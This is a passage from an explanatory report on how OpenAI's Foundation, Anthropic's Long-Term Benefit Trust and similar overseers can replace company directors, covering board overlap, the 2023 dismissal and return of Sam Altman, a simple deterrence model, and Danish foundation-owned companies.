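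Nobody outside the Foundation chooses its directors. Bylaws from 2016 let a majority of the nonprofit's directors add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. If that rule still applies, a majority could remove a dissenter from the Foundation's board.

Until September 2026, the overlap between the two boards made the Foundation's removal power almost useless in a close dispute. Suppose the company's board narrowly favours releasing a model, and the losing side asks the Foundation to replace some of the directors who voted for it. Assume also that directors on both boards vote the same way each time, that those who sit only on the Foundation's board oppose the release, that everyone attends, and that a majority decides.

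| Period | Company's board, for and against release | Foundation's board, for and against release | Can opponents replace directors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to July 2026 | 4–3 | 4–4 | No |
| July to September 2026 | 5–4 | 5–5 | No |
| Since September 2026 | 5–4 | 5–6 | Yes |

When Kolter was the only separate director, opponents of the release could at best tie the Foundation's vote. Christiano's arrival made a majority possible, but only if the company's board approves the release 5–4. If it approves 6–3, opponents also lose at the Foundation, 6–5.

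Directors might vote differently on the two boards because their duties differ. As Foundation directors they must serve the mission, while as company directors they usually balance it against other interests. On safety, however, they must consider only the mission on both boards. That reduces the conflict between their roles, but it also gives them little reason to change their minds when they meet as the Foundation's board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the annual training on these duties that the memorandum requires.

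OpenAI replies that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together. Shared directors do learn about the company's plans early and can vote on them directly, while a separate overseer may learn about a problem too late. But the Foundation is less likely to correct the company's board if its own directors have already made up their minds as members of that board. The safety committee is therefore probably a stronger check than the power to remove directors.

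The Foundation would still have a financial interest in the company if every shared director were replaced. By December 2026 it had become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain worry that the warrant could make the Foundation favour speed over caution. Its directors don't receive the gains personally, but they may want more money for its charitable work. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no such interest in Anthropic.

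### Did OpenAI meet the deadline for a second separate director?

The states gave OpenAI until 28 October 2026 to have a second Foundation director who was not on the company's board. In July, OpenAI instead added Vélez and Vince to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

Christiano joined on 9 September. He is a former OpenAI employee who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems acting in people's interests. He later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. He also joined the safety committee.

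Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's requirement for at least two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board. California's wording is less clear, because it requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means a director when the parties signed in October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify, and one of the original directors should have left the company's board. OpenAI's description of a second director who would "transition" to the Foundation supports this reading.

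The stricter reading would serve little purpose, because a new director can be at least as independent as an existing one. In 2025 Not For Private Gain itself urged OpenAI to appoint a new director with relevant expertise. Neither attorney general appears to have said publicly whether OpenAI met the deadline.

One reader of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* doubted that he would be independent, arguing that AI companies had captured much of the AI safety field and that by joining OpenAI he was giving up the ability to speak honestly about them. However, a critic who stayed outside OpenAI would have no vote on the committee that can stop a release.

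### What a listing could change

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement for a possible share sale, but it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The July appointments were part of its preparations. Vince was to chair the company's audit committee, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. A listing was still only a possibility in October.

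OpenAI had not changed the company's charter by early September, and no public plan would remove the Foundation's power to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that this power and the safety committee's contract would remain in place after a stock market listing. An amendment to remove the power would need the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to the states.

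A listing could weaken the Foundation even without any amendment. Selling new shares to the public would reduce its percentage of the votes, so other shareholders could more easily reach the two-thirds needed to remove a director. They would still have to organise many investors, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

OpenAI would probably qualify as a controlled company, since one holder chooses its whole board. But the memorandum requires every member of its audit, pay and nominating committees to be independent, even if the exchange's rules allow otherwise. Altman therefore could not sit on the nominating committee, although Daniela Amodei sits on Anthropic's. A public filing might reveal the safety committee's contract, because US companies that sell shares to the public generally have to publish their most important agreements.

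## The case that these powers exist only on paper

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation can replace the whole board of OpenAI's operating company at one meeting, and Anthropic's trustees can dismiss three directors in a day. Many legal scholars doubt that either body would do so when a lot of money is at stake. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a "standard critique" that such overseers will do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all want profit, and the goal of benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to reward an overseer for pursuing it.

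Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, argue that companies that combine profit with a public mission, such as OpenAI, have no enforceable way to hold their leaders to that mission. They describe public-interest directors' influence as "largely symbolic" (quoted in Fried and Reiter). The sceptics' case has five parts, though not every sceptic accepts all of them.

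### Overseers learn what managers tell them

Managers run the tests and write the board papers, and an overseer who has not heard of a problem cannot object to it. Overseers may also misjudge the people around them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review note, suggests that OpenAI's nonprofit board was too far from daily work to foresee how employees and Microsoft would react when it dismissed Sam Altman. The note presents this as speculation.

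A more powerful overseer may hear even less, because a chief executive has less reason to share bad news with someone who might act on it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models companies that make their boards less independent so that information keeps reaching them. Overseers can also have little time to act. According to Fried and Reiter, Anthropic's charter before the listing gave the trustees only five days' notice of certain major transactions.

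Defenders reply that the trustees can request information, and that the directors they choose can question managers at every board meeting. thezvi reports that Anthropic has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, though it is unclear whether the evaluators would tell the trustees what they find. A manager's refusal to answer can itself be a reason for delay, so an overseer does not need to know everything. But these replies don't address problems that managers have hidden or failed to notice.

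### Insiders help choose the overseers

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also run the company they oversee. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of its board. Fried and Reiter, writing that spring, count Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, among the four Trust appointees. If they are right, the Trust had chosen only three directors from outside the company. By October, loops listed Amodei as a director elected by ordinary shareholders and Chris Liddell as one appointed by the Trust.

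Sceptics also doubt that the trustees have the right expertise. The first five included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. By mid-2026 Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, counted only three trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. He thought the group could handle foreign policy and economic disruption but was less well equipped for the risk of losing control of AI. Thezvi similarly sees the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

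Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trustees are independent because they have no financial interest in the company. *Amoral Drift* adds that trustees with one-year terms may not serve long enough to become loyal to management, but doubts that they will come to feel an owner's responsibility for the company. A trustee's profession is also an imperfect guide to his views. Kingston notes that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI.

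### Removal is too drastic for most disputes

Most disagreements about safety are matters of degree. A trustee may want three more weeks of testing when managers think one is enough. Dismissing directors over a two-week difference would cause a public crisis and would not by itself delay the model's release. Fried and Reiter point out that Anthropic's trustees lack the OpenAI Foundation's vetoes, which an overseer can use as leverage in a negotiation.

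The usual reply is that directors may insist on the extra testing because they know the trustees could dismiss them. Fried and Reiter reason the same way about the shareholders' power to override the Trust, which they call a "kill switch". They expect fear of it to stop the Trust's directors from going too far. It is hard to accept that an unused override can weaken the trustees but deny that an unused removal right can restrain managers.

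But outsiders can seldom tell whether such a threat has worked, and serious disputes can stay hidden for years. At the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, independent directors with power over its social mission settled their conflicts with its owner, Unilever, in private for about two decades.

### Employees and investors can punish its use

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies gradually abandon their social commitments. In their theory, a bidder offers a high price for a company because it expects to make more money by dropping the commitments. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision to sell won't determine whether the bid succeeds, so they don't feel responsible for the outcome. To avoid such a takeover, directors drop the commitments themselves.

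*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders when they had more to fear from employees and suppliers. It calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they own valuable stakes and provide skills or computing power the company can't easily replace. In February 2024, a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Its staff could easily find work elsewhere. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. In November 2023, pressure from employees and Microsoft helped him get his job back within days.

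Anthropic has powerful suppliers too. It plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes. Both companies also own large stakes in Anthropic. But Anthropic must pay these sums however much computing power it uses, so delaying a model would threaten the value of Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic more than their sales to it.

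Companies could reduce this pressure by changing how they pay people. *Amoral Drift* suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it does not, with a body like the Trust judging the results. But such awards usually pay out after three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. The note also considers two kinds of debt that could raise cash to pay staff and suppliers instead of giving them shares, though few investors would want to buy either. A company would not have to repay one kind if it kept its social commitments, and the other would turn into shares if it abandoned them.

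Anthropic has at least warned investors that its mission might lead it to delay or give up opportunities, even if shareholders lost money in the near term, NDTV Profit reports. People who bought shares after that warning have less reason to feel cheated by a delay, but they can still sell. Engineers can also leave and, as Fried and Reiter note, take an abandoned project to a rival or start their own company.

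### Those who granted the power can take it back

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected in 2024 that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could act against shareholders' wishes. Since the listing, the founders and employees together can apparently overrule the Trust.

The OpenAI Foundation looks safer, because OpenAI can't end its agreement with California on its own. But the two parties could agree to change it, and Fortune (2026) reports that Fried has suggested OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to do so. He and Reiter also doubt that the attorneys general have the will, the means or the political influence to make the Foundation pursue its mission.

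Fried and Reiter do not expect Anthropic's investors to use their override when humanity is in real danger. Most investors would not want to, and the others might fear public criticism or government intervention. The override is more likely to matter when the Trust's directors seem unreasonable and few people would defend them. This is reassuring if the danger is obvious, but if experts disagree about it, investors who would lose money from a delay will be judging whether the delay is reasonable.

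Fried and Reiter also predict that few companies will install overseers whom investors cannot dismiss. In their view, overseers may do too much as well as too little, because they answer to nobody and gain nothing by deciding well. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it risked wiping out the company's investors. The dismissal is evidence against the claim that overseers never act, but Altman's quick return supports the claim that their actions may not last.

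### How large does a threat have to be?

A simple model shows how the parts of the sceptics' case reinforce one another. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any company.

Suppose managers want to take a step that the overseer opposes, such as releasing a model early, and the step is worth *G* to them. Let *a* be the chance that the overseer acts by removing directors, *s* the chance that the removal sticks, and *L* the managers' loss if it does. They refrain if:

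*a* × *s* × *L* > *G*

If *a* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.3, the managers have a 3% chance of suffering the loss, so *L* must exceed about 33 times *G*. Few losses are that large. A chief executive who loses the job keeps any shares already earned and could probably raise money for a new company.

The overseer also has to decide whether acting is worthwhile. It bears a cost *C*, such as a public crisis or the departure of key staff, whether or not the removal lasts. It gets the benefit *B* only if the removal sticks. It therefore acts only if:

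*s* × *B* > *C*

A low *s* weakens the threat because it makes a removal less likely to last and the overseer less likely to attempt one. For example, suppose *C* varies between disputes and is equally likely to be any amount from zero to three times *B*. The chance that the overseer acts is then *s* ÷ 3, and managers refrain only if *L* exceeds 3*G* ÷ *s*².

| Chance that a removal sticks (*s*) | Chance that the overseer acts (*a*) | Loss needed to deter managers (*L*) |
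|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | More than 133 times *G* |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | More than 33 times *G* |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | More than 8.3 times *G* |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | More than 3.7 times *G* |

Halving the chance that a removal lasts quadruples the necessary loss. Making removals more likely to last, for example by having replacement directors ready, reduces the necessary loss just as sharply.

Defenders can reply that *s* depends on the dispute, because employees and investors would find it harder to reverse a removal if the evidence of danger was clear. But then the threat of removal is strongest against flagrant misconduct and weakest against a disputed risk, which is also where shareholder votes do worst. The model also treats each dispute separately, whereas managers who expect to deal with the same overseers for years may give way on a small matter to keep their goodwill.

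Milder rights may deter more because their holders are more willing to use them. Withholding consent to a release, for example, has much less serious consequences for an overseer than dismissing directors. OpenAI's safety committee has already requested two delays.

A duty to publish works without any decision by the overseer. Suppose managers would gain *G* by going ahead with a release, but the company must publish its safety results first. If there is a 90% chance that a bad result becomes public and they lose twice *G*, their expected loss is 1.8 times *G*, so they refrain. If they instead face a dismissal in which they would lose 30 times *G*, but which has only a 3% chance of happening and lasting, their expected loss is 0.9 times *G*, so they go ahead. Publication is a weaker deterrent when readers can't tell whether a result is bad.

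### Can only governments do the job?

Some critics think no arrangement inside a company is enough. *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023) reports a Harvard expert's view that corporate governance can't handle potentially catastrophic risks from AI, and that public governance is inevitable. Roberto Tallarita, a legal scholar, argued in 2023 that AI companies' need for huge investments would make it hard for even creative structures to "tame the profit motive". In November 2026, he and Frazier discussed Anthropic's listing as an experiment in corporate governance in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026).

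*Amoral Drift* reaches a similar conclusion because employees and investors who doubt the danger can take their skills and money to less careful companies. Fried and Reiter add that if overseers stop one company from taking a profitable risk, rivals without overseers will take it. Anthropic seems to share some of this concern. As thezvi reads its registration statement, the company will not slow AI development unless the whole industry does. A law can apply to every developer in a country, whether or not their founders wanted an overseer.

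But public regulation and private overseers can be combined. Fried and Reiter accept that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes this quickly, and that overseers inside companies could help. An overseer can respond to a danger that no law covers yet. OpenAI already has both kinds of check, since two states can enforce the Foundation's duty to its mission.

Laws could also strengthen the overseers by requiring companies to give them safety results, publish the documents that define their powers and wait several months before overriding them. Levine-Schnur and Ofir go further and call for new legal forms of organisation before the present ones become too entrenched to change. The main danger in combining the two approaches is that a company could cite its trust or foundation as a reason it needs no regulation.

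### Where sceptics and defenders disagree

On the day of Anthropic's listing, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who "actually gets to say no" when mission and profit conflict. Sceptics and defenders answer differently because they disagree on four questions:

1. **Do the holders act?** Sceptics expect overseers to stay quiet because they know too little, owe their seats to insiders or fear a crisis. Defenders expect them to act rarely, but often enough for managers to take the threat seriously.
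2. **Does the act stick?** A removal achieves little if employees, investors or suppliers can reverse it within days. Defenders think a well-prepared overseer with strong evidence could withstand the pressure.
3. **Do the directors they choose decide differently?** If new directors would approve the same release, even a removal that lasts changes nothing.
4. **Can the power be taken away?** Founders, shareholders or officials may be able to change the rules after an overseer acts. What matters is how many of them must agree, how quickly they can do it and whether they would profit from the change.

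## Can a removal be made to stick? OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. This is the only known case in which a board that shareholders did not choose has dismissed the head of a leading AI developer.

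Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which produced depositions in 2025 and a trial in 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May 2026, within two hours of beginning deliberations, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jurors were considering Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose and did not have to decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

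### The board before the dismissal

In 2023 the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. governed the for-profit subsidiary that ran ChatGPT. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. A nonprofit has no owners, so the directors owed loyalty to its mission and had no duty to maximise investors' profits. Microsoft had agreed to invest about $13 billion, and a 2023 agreement gave it 49% of the subsidiary's profits up to a cap, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). But Microsoft had no vote on who sat on the board.

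Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who became a director in 2018, testified that this structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors. It depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no shares in OpenAI: McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A simple majority could dismiss the chief executive, so if Altman and Brockman opposed it, all four other members had to agree.

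Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. In his October 2025 deposition, reproduced on the forum LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he was waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, left during 2023. Before they left, the board had nine members, and dismissing Altman would have taken five votes.

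The remaining directors could not agree on replacements. They considered four AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Toner testified that Altman mostly proposed people with start-up backgrounds and contributed significantly to the deadlock.

### What the directors had heard

Toner testified that no single act led to the dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. In the deposition that Heath quotes, McCauley agreed that six matters had contributed:

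- the failure to add independent directors, including an AI safety expert
- Altman's statement that OpenAI's internal safety board had approved three enhancements to its GPT-4 model
- his failure to disclose that OpenAI had released a test of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's review
- his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release
- his claim that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board
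- his claim that OpenAI's lawyers had told him a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review

Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The directors also discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, although he had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

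The independent directors learned about some of the other problems from two executives. Sutskever told Toner about his concerns in 2023. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of turning executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, by disappearing email, because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear".

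The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Sutskever did not interview several of the people it mentioned and knew of no one on the board who had, though he suggested people the directors could talk to. He accepted Murati's account of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute and later realised that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He testified that he had learned nothing that changed his view, but that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

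### From dismissal to return

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023), but gave no examples. It also removed Altman and Brockman as directors. The board expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he resigned that day. Three more staff followed, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

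**Saturday 18 November.** Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had his lawyers prepare documents for a new company that could employ OpenAI's staff, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea, while Toner thought it worth considering as one of several difficult options. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first.

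On Sunday 19 November, the directors were negotiating over Altman's possible return. D'Angelo sought an arrangement the board could accept, but Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. Murati had by then tried to rehire Altman herself. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, and publicly stood by their decision to remove Altman.

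**Monday 20 November.** Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. OpenAI employees sent the board a letter threatening to join the two men at Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed. Field puts the eventual number of signatures at more than 750, at a company of about 770 people.

On **Tuesday 21 November**, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. The announcement came late in the evening in San Francisco, when it was already 22 November on the East Coast. Shear had held the job for about two days.

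Employees had an immediate financial reason to want the crisis to end. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after he returned.

### What remains disputed

Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a special committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the events. The firm held dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but kept the full report private, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

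According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had acted within its broad discretion. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without holding a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if it is not obliged to, so this last finding does not mean the dismissal was wrong.

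David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, took a harder line, saying that a nonprofit board cannot accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely tells others that it did not need one, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was asked to assume that this had happened, which is disputed. Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

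It is also unclear how much the dismissal had to do with safety. WilmerHale found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, yet three of McCauley's six incidents involved safety reviews. Both can be true if the directors objected to being misled about the reviews but had not concluded that the models were dangerous. WilmerHale's full report might settle this. Zilis, one of the directors who had left earlier in 2023, complained that WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened, but she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

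Witnesses also disagree about Murati's role in Altman's removal. She testified that her concerns were only about management and that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Toner testified that conversations with Murati were a significant factor in the decision to remove him, and that Murati then seemed uninterested in telling her team this.

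Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). The size of that offer may have made a demand unnecessary.

Altman's alleged conduct was not flagrant misconduct as defined earlier, because the facts were private and disputed and investors had lost nothing. Ordinary shareholders would probably have left him in his job. The nonprofit's directors removed him, but they could not make their decision last. There are three main explanations.

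### Was the board's power too weak?

The board appears to have had enough legal power to dismiss Altman, since nobody blocked the dismissal or overturned it without the directors' agreement. Investors had no vote, no court intervened, and WilmerHale accepted that the board had the authority to dismiss him.

After Sutskever changed his mind, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could still outvote him three to one, because Altman and Brockman had lost their seats and only four directors remained. They also replaced an interim chief executive who opposed them. Altman returned because the board eventually agreed to it.

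The directors could choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not make anyone work there. California law generally doesn't let employers stop their staff from joining a competitor. More votes or firmer control over board seats would not have solved this problem.

### Did the directors use their power badly?

If poor execution caused the reversal, people who might have accepted the dismissal should have turned against the board because of how it acted, and there is plenty of evidence that they did. Staff complained about the process in their letter. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and said he could not get clear answers from the directors, according to Courthouse News.

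The directors also lacked a committed successor. According to Toner, Murati had not wanted to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati should have helped to do that. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". It was risky to appoint someone whose support depended on how other people reacted. Shear, who came from outside, then had almost no time to win over the staff.

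The directors had also not prepared for opposition. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that they did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side, check either man's personnel file or consult Microsoft. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". He later said the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced in board matters.

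Some of these mistakes were hard to avoid. The four directors had exactly the votes they needed, and replacing any one of them with an ally of Altman would have left the board split three against three. Altman had already suggested in April 2023 that D'Angelo should leave. In October, after Toner published an article that praised Anthropic, Sutskever at one point supported her departure too. A long inquiry or a warning to Microsoft could have alerted Altman in time to save his job. Publishing the evidence would also have exposed the executives who supplied it.

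Better explanations might not have been enough. Murati already knew many of the complaints, and by her own account the directors explained their reasons to her again that Sunday night, but she was still the first to sign the letter. People who feared for their shares or their company also had a reason to criticise the process, because that sounds more principled than saying they did not want to lose money.

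### Could staff and investors defeat any removal?

If this explanation is correct, employees and Microsoft had so much to lose that they would have resisted even a well-prepared dismissal, and the directors would have backed down even if they still believed they were right.

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated in texts to Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Nadella's offer let staff leave OpenAI without necessarily giving up that wealth. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and, according to Musk's lawyers, had rights to its existing technology, so the staff could have carried on with much of the same work there.

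This gave employees a strong reason to join the threat to leave. Someone who leaves with nearly all their colleagues, for a company that will pay for their shares, gives up much less than someone who resigns alone. Staying becomes the greater risk, because shares in a company that has lost most of its staff may be worth very little. Once most employees seemed ready to go, even someone who agreed with the board had a reason to sign.

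Sutskever's behaviour fits this reasoning. He had wanted Altman dismissed, but signed the letter because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. He testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity, which was worth about $4 billion. That is hard to verify, and he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, but fear for the company could have been enough to persuade him.

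Executives told the other directors that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission, and Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it could be consistent. But if the staff carried out their threat to move to Microsoft, they would continue building powerful AI without a nonprofit board overseeing them. A director worried about safety could therefore prefer an OpenAI run by Altman to one with no staff, even without trusting him.

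One case does not prove that staff and investors would defeat every removal. Microsoft was an unusually powerful ally for Altman because it had the money, computers and technology rights to hire almost all of OpenAI's staff at once. Altman was also popular, and employees might not have followed a different chief executive. Employees risked little by signing the letter, so nobody knows how many would have left.

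Poor preparation and outside pressure probably both contributed to the reversal. Microsoft and the staff had the means to reverse the dismissal, and the board's silence made it easier for them to unite. With a willing successor and evidence it could publish, the board might have kept enough employees to make leaving look risky to the rest. In the earlier deterrence model, preparation would have raised the chance that the removal lasted, but the money at stake could still have kept that chance low.

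### What survived the reversal

| Period | Directors of the nonprofit |
|---|---|
| Until 17 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| 17 to 21 November 2023 | D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| After the agreement to bring Altman back | D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor |
| From March 2024 | The same three, with Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo |

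The nonprofit kept control of the company, and investors gained no right to choose its directors. Microsoft received only a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in 2024. Altman's two publicly known concessions were to return without a board seat and to accept an investigation into what had happened. Within four months, the investigation had ended and he was a director again.

The old board also won some influence over its replacement. D'Angelo stayed, and neither Altman nor Brockman joined the new board at first. But McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had previously proposed him as a director. She recalled that when D'Angelo interviewed Taylor for a seat, Taylor mentioned his long relationship with Altman. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence.

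The new board adopted governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for staff to report wrongdoing. The hotline could give directors a source of information other than screenshots that executives share in secret. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in that field. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded two teams that worked on long-term risks, although there is no direct evidence that the change of directors caused this.

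OpenAI's later rules address some of the weaknesses that the dismissal exposed. The safety committee can now delay a model, so an overseer with a limited objection no longer has to challenge the company's leadership. Dismissing the chief executive now requires a two-thirds vote of the non-employee directors. That rule would have made a dismissal easier in 2023, because two of the three independent directors could have approved it without Sutskever. It makes a dismissal harder on today's larger board, though staff might find a decision backed by more directors more convincing.

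Anthropic published the basic design of its Trust two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so the dismissal could not have informed that design. Trustees who wanted a new chief executive would need directors willing to face a similar fight. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, or join the founders in overruling the Trust.

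## How foundations, press trustees and mission boards have used such powers

Charities and independent trustees oversaw companies long before AI developers existed. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, took control of the Danish brewery in 1882. Some own enough voting shares to choose a company's directors. Others own few shares or none, and rely on a contract, a promise to a government or a single special share.

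Most of the disputes below became known because they turned into public conflicts. Outsiders seldom hear about it when an owner drops a plan after a trustee's private warning, so these disputes can't show how often such overseers succeed.

### Companies that foundations own

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in a business, usually because the founder donated the shares instead of leaving them to heirs. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) reports that in Denmark the gift is irrevocable and such foundations control about a quarter of the 100 largest companies. A foundation's board members generally elect their own successors. They receive fixed pay and no share of the profits. Danish regulators can replace them only for gross violations, and Hansmann and Thomsen knew of just one recent case.

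Nobody on such a board gains from higher profits, so economists might expect it to tolerate bad managers. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* by comparing 394 Danish foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. After adjusting for factors such as company size and the number of managers, they found that foundation-owned companies had about seven fewer senior manager departures a year per 100 companies. But after a loss, departures rose by about 11 per 100 at these companies and by fewer than three per 100 elsewhere, which closed the gap.

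The reaction to losses is less certain than the lower turnover, and among companies with at least 100 employees it was too weak to distinguish from chance. *The Governance of Industrial Foundations* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, found that foundation-owned companies were more likely to replace directors, but not executives, after a loss.

Foundation-owned companies also last longer. Thomsen and colleagues estimate that 30% survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. This is partly because founders often set up foundations about 30 years after starting the company, so businesses that failed early never became foundation-owned. But the gap remains among companies that reached age 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned ones had closed or merged, compared with about 80% of the others. The researchers warn that founders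 may choose foundation ownership for companies that were already cautious and stable.

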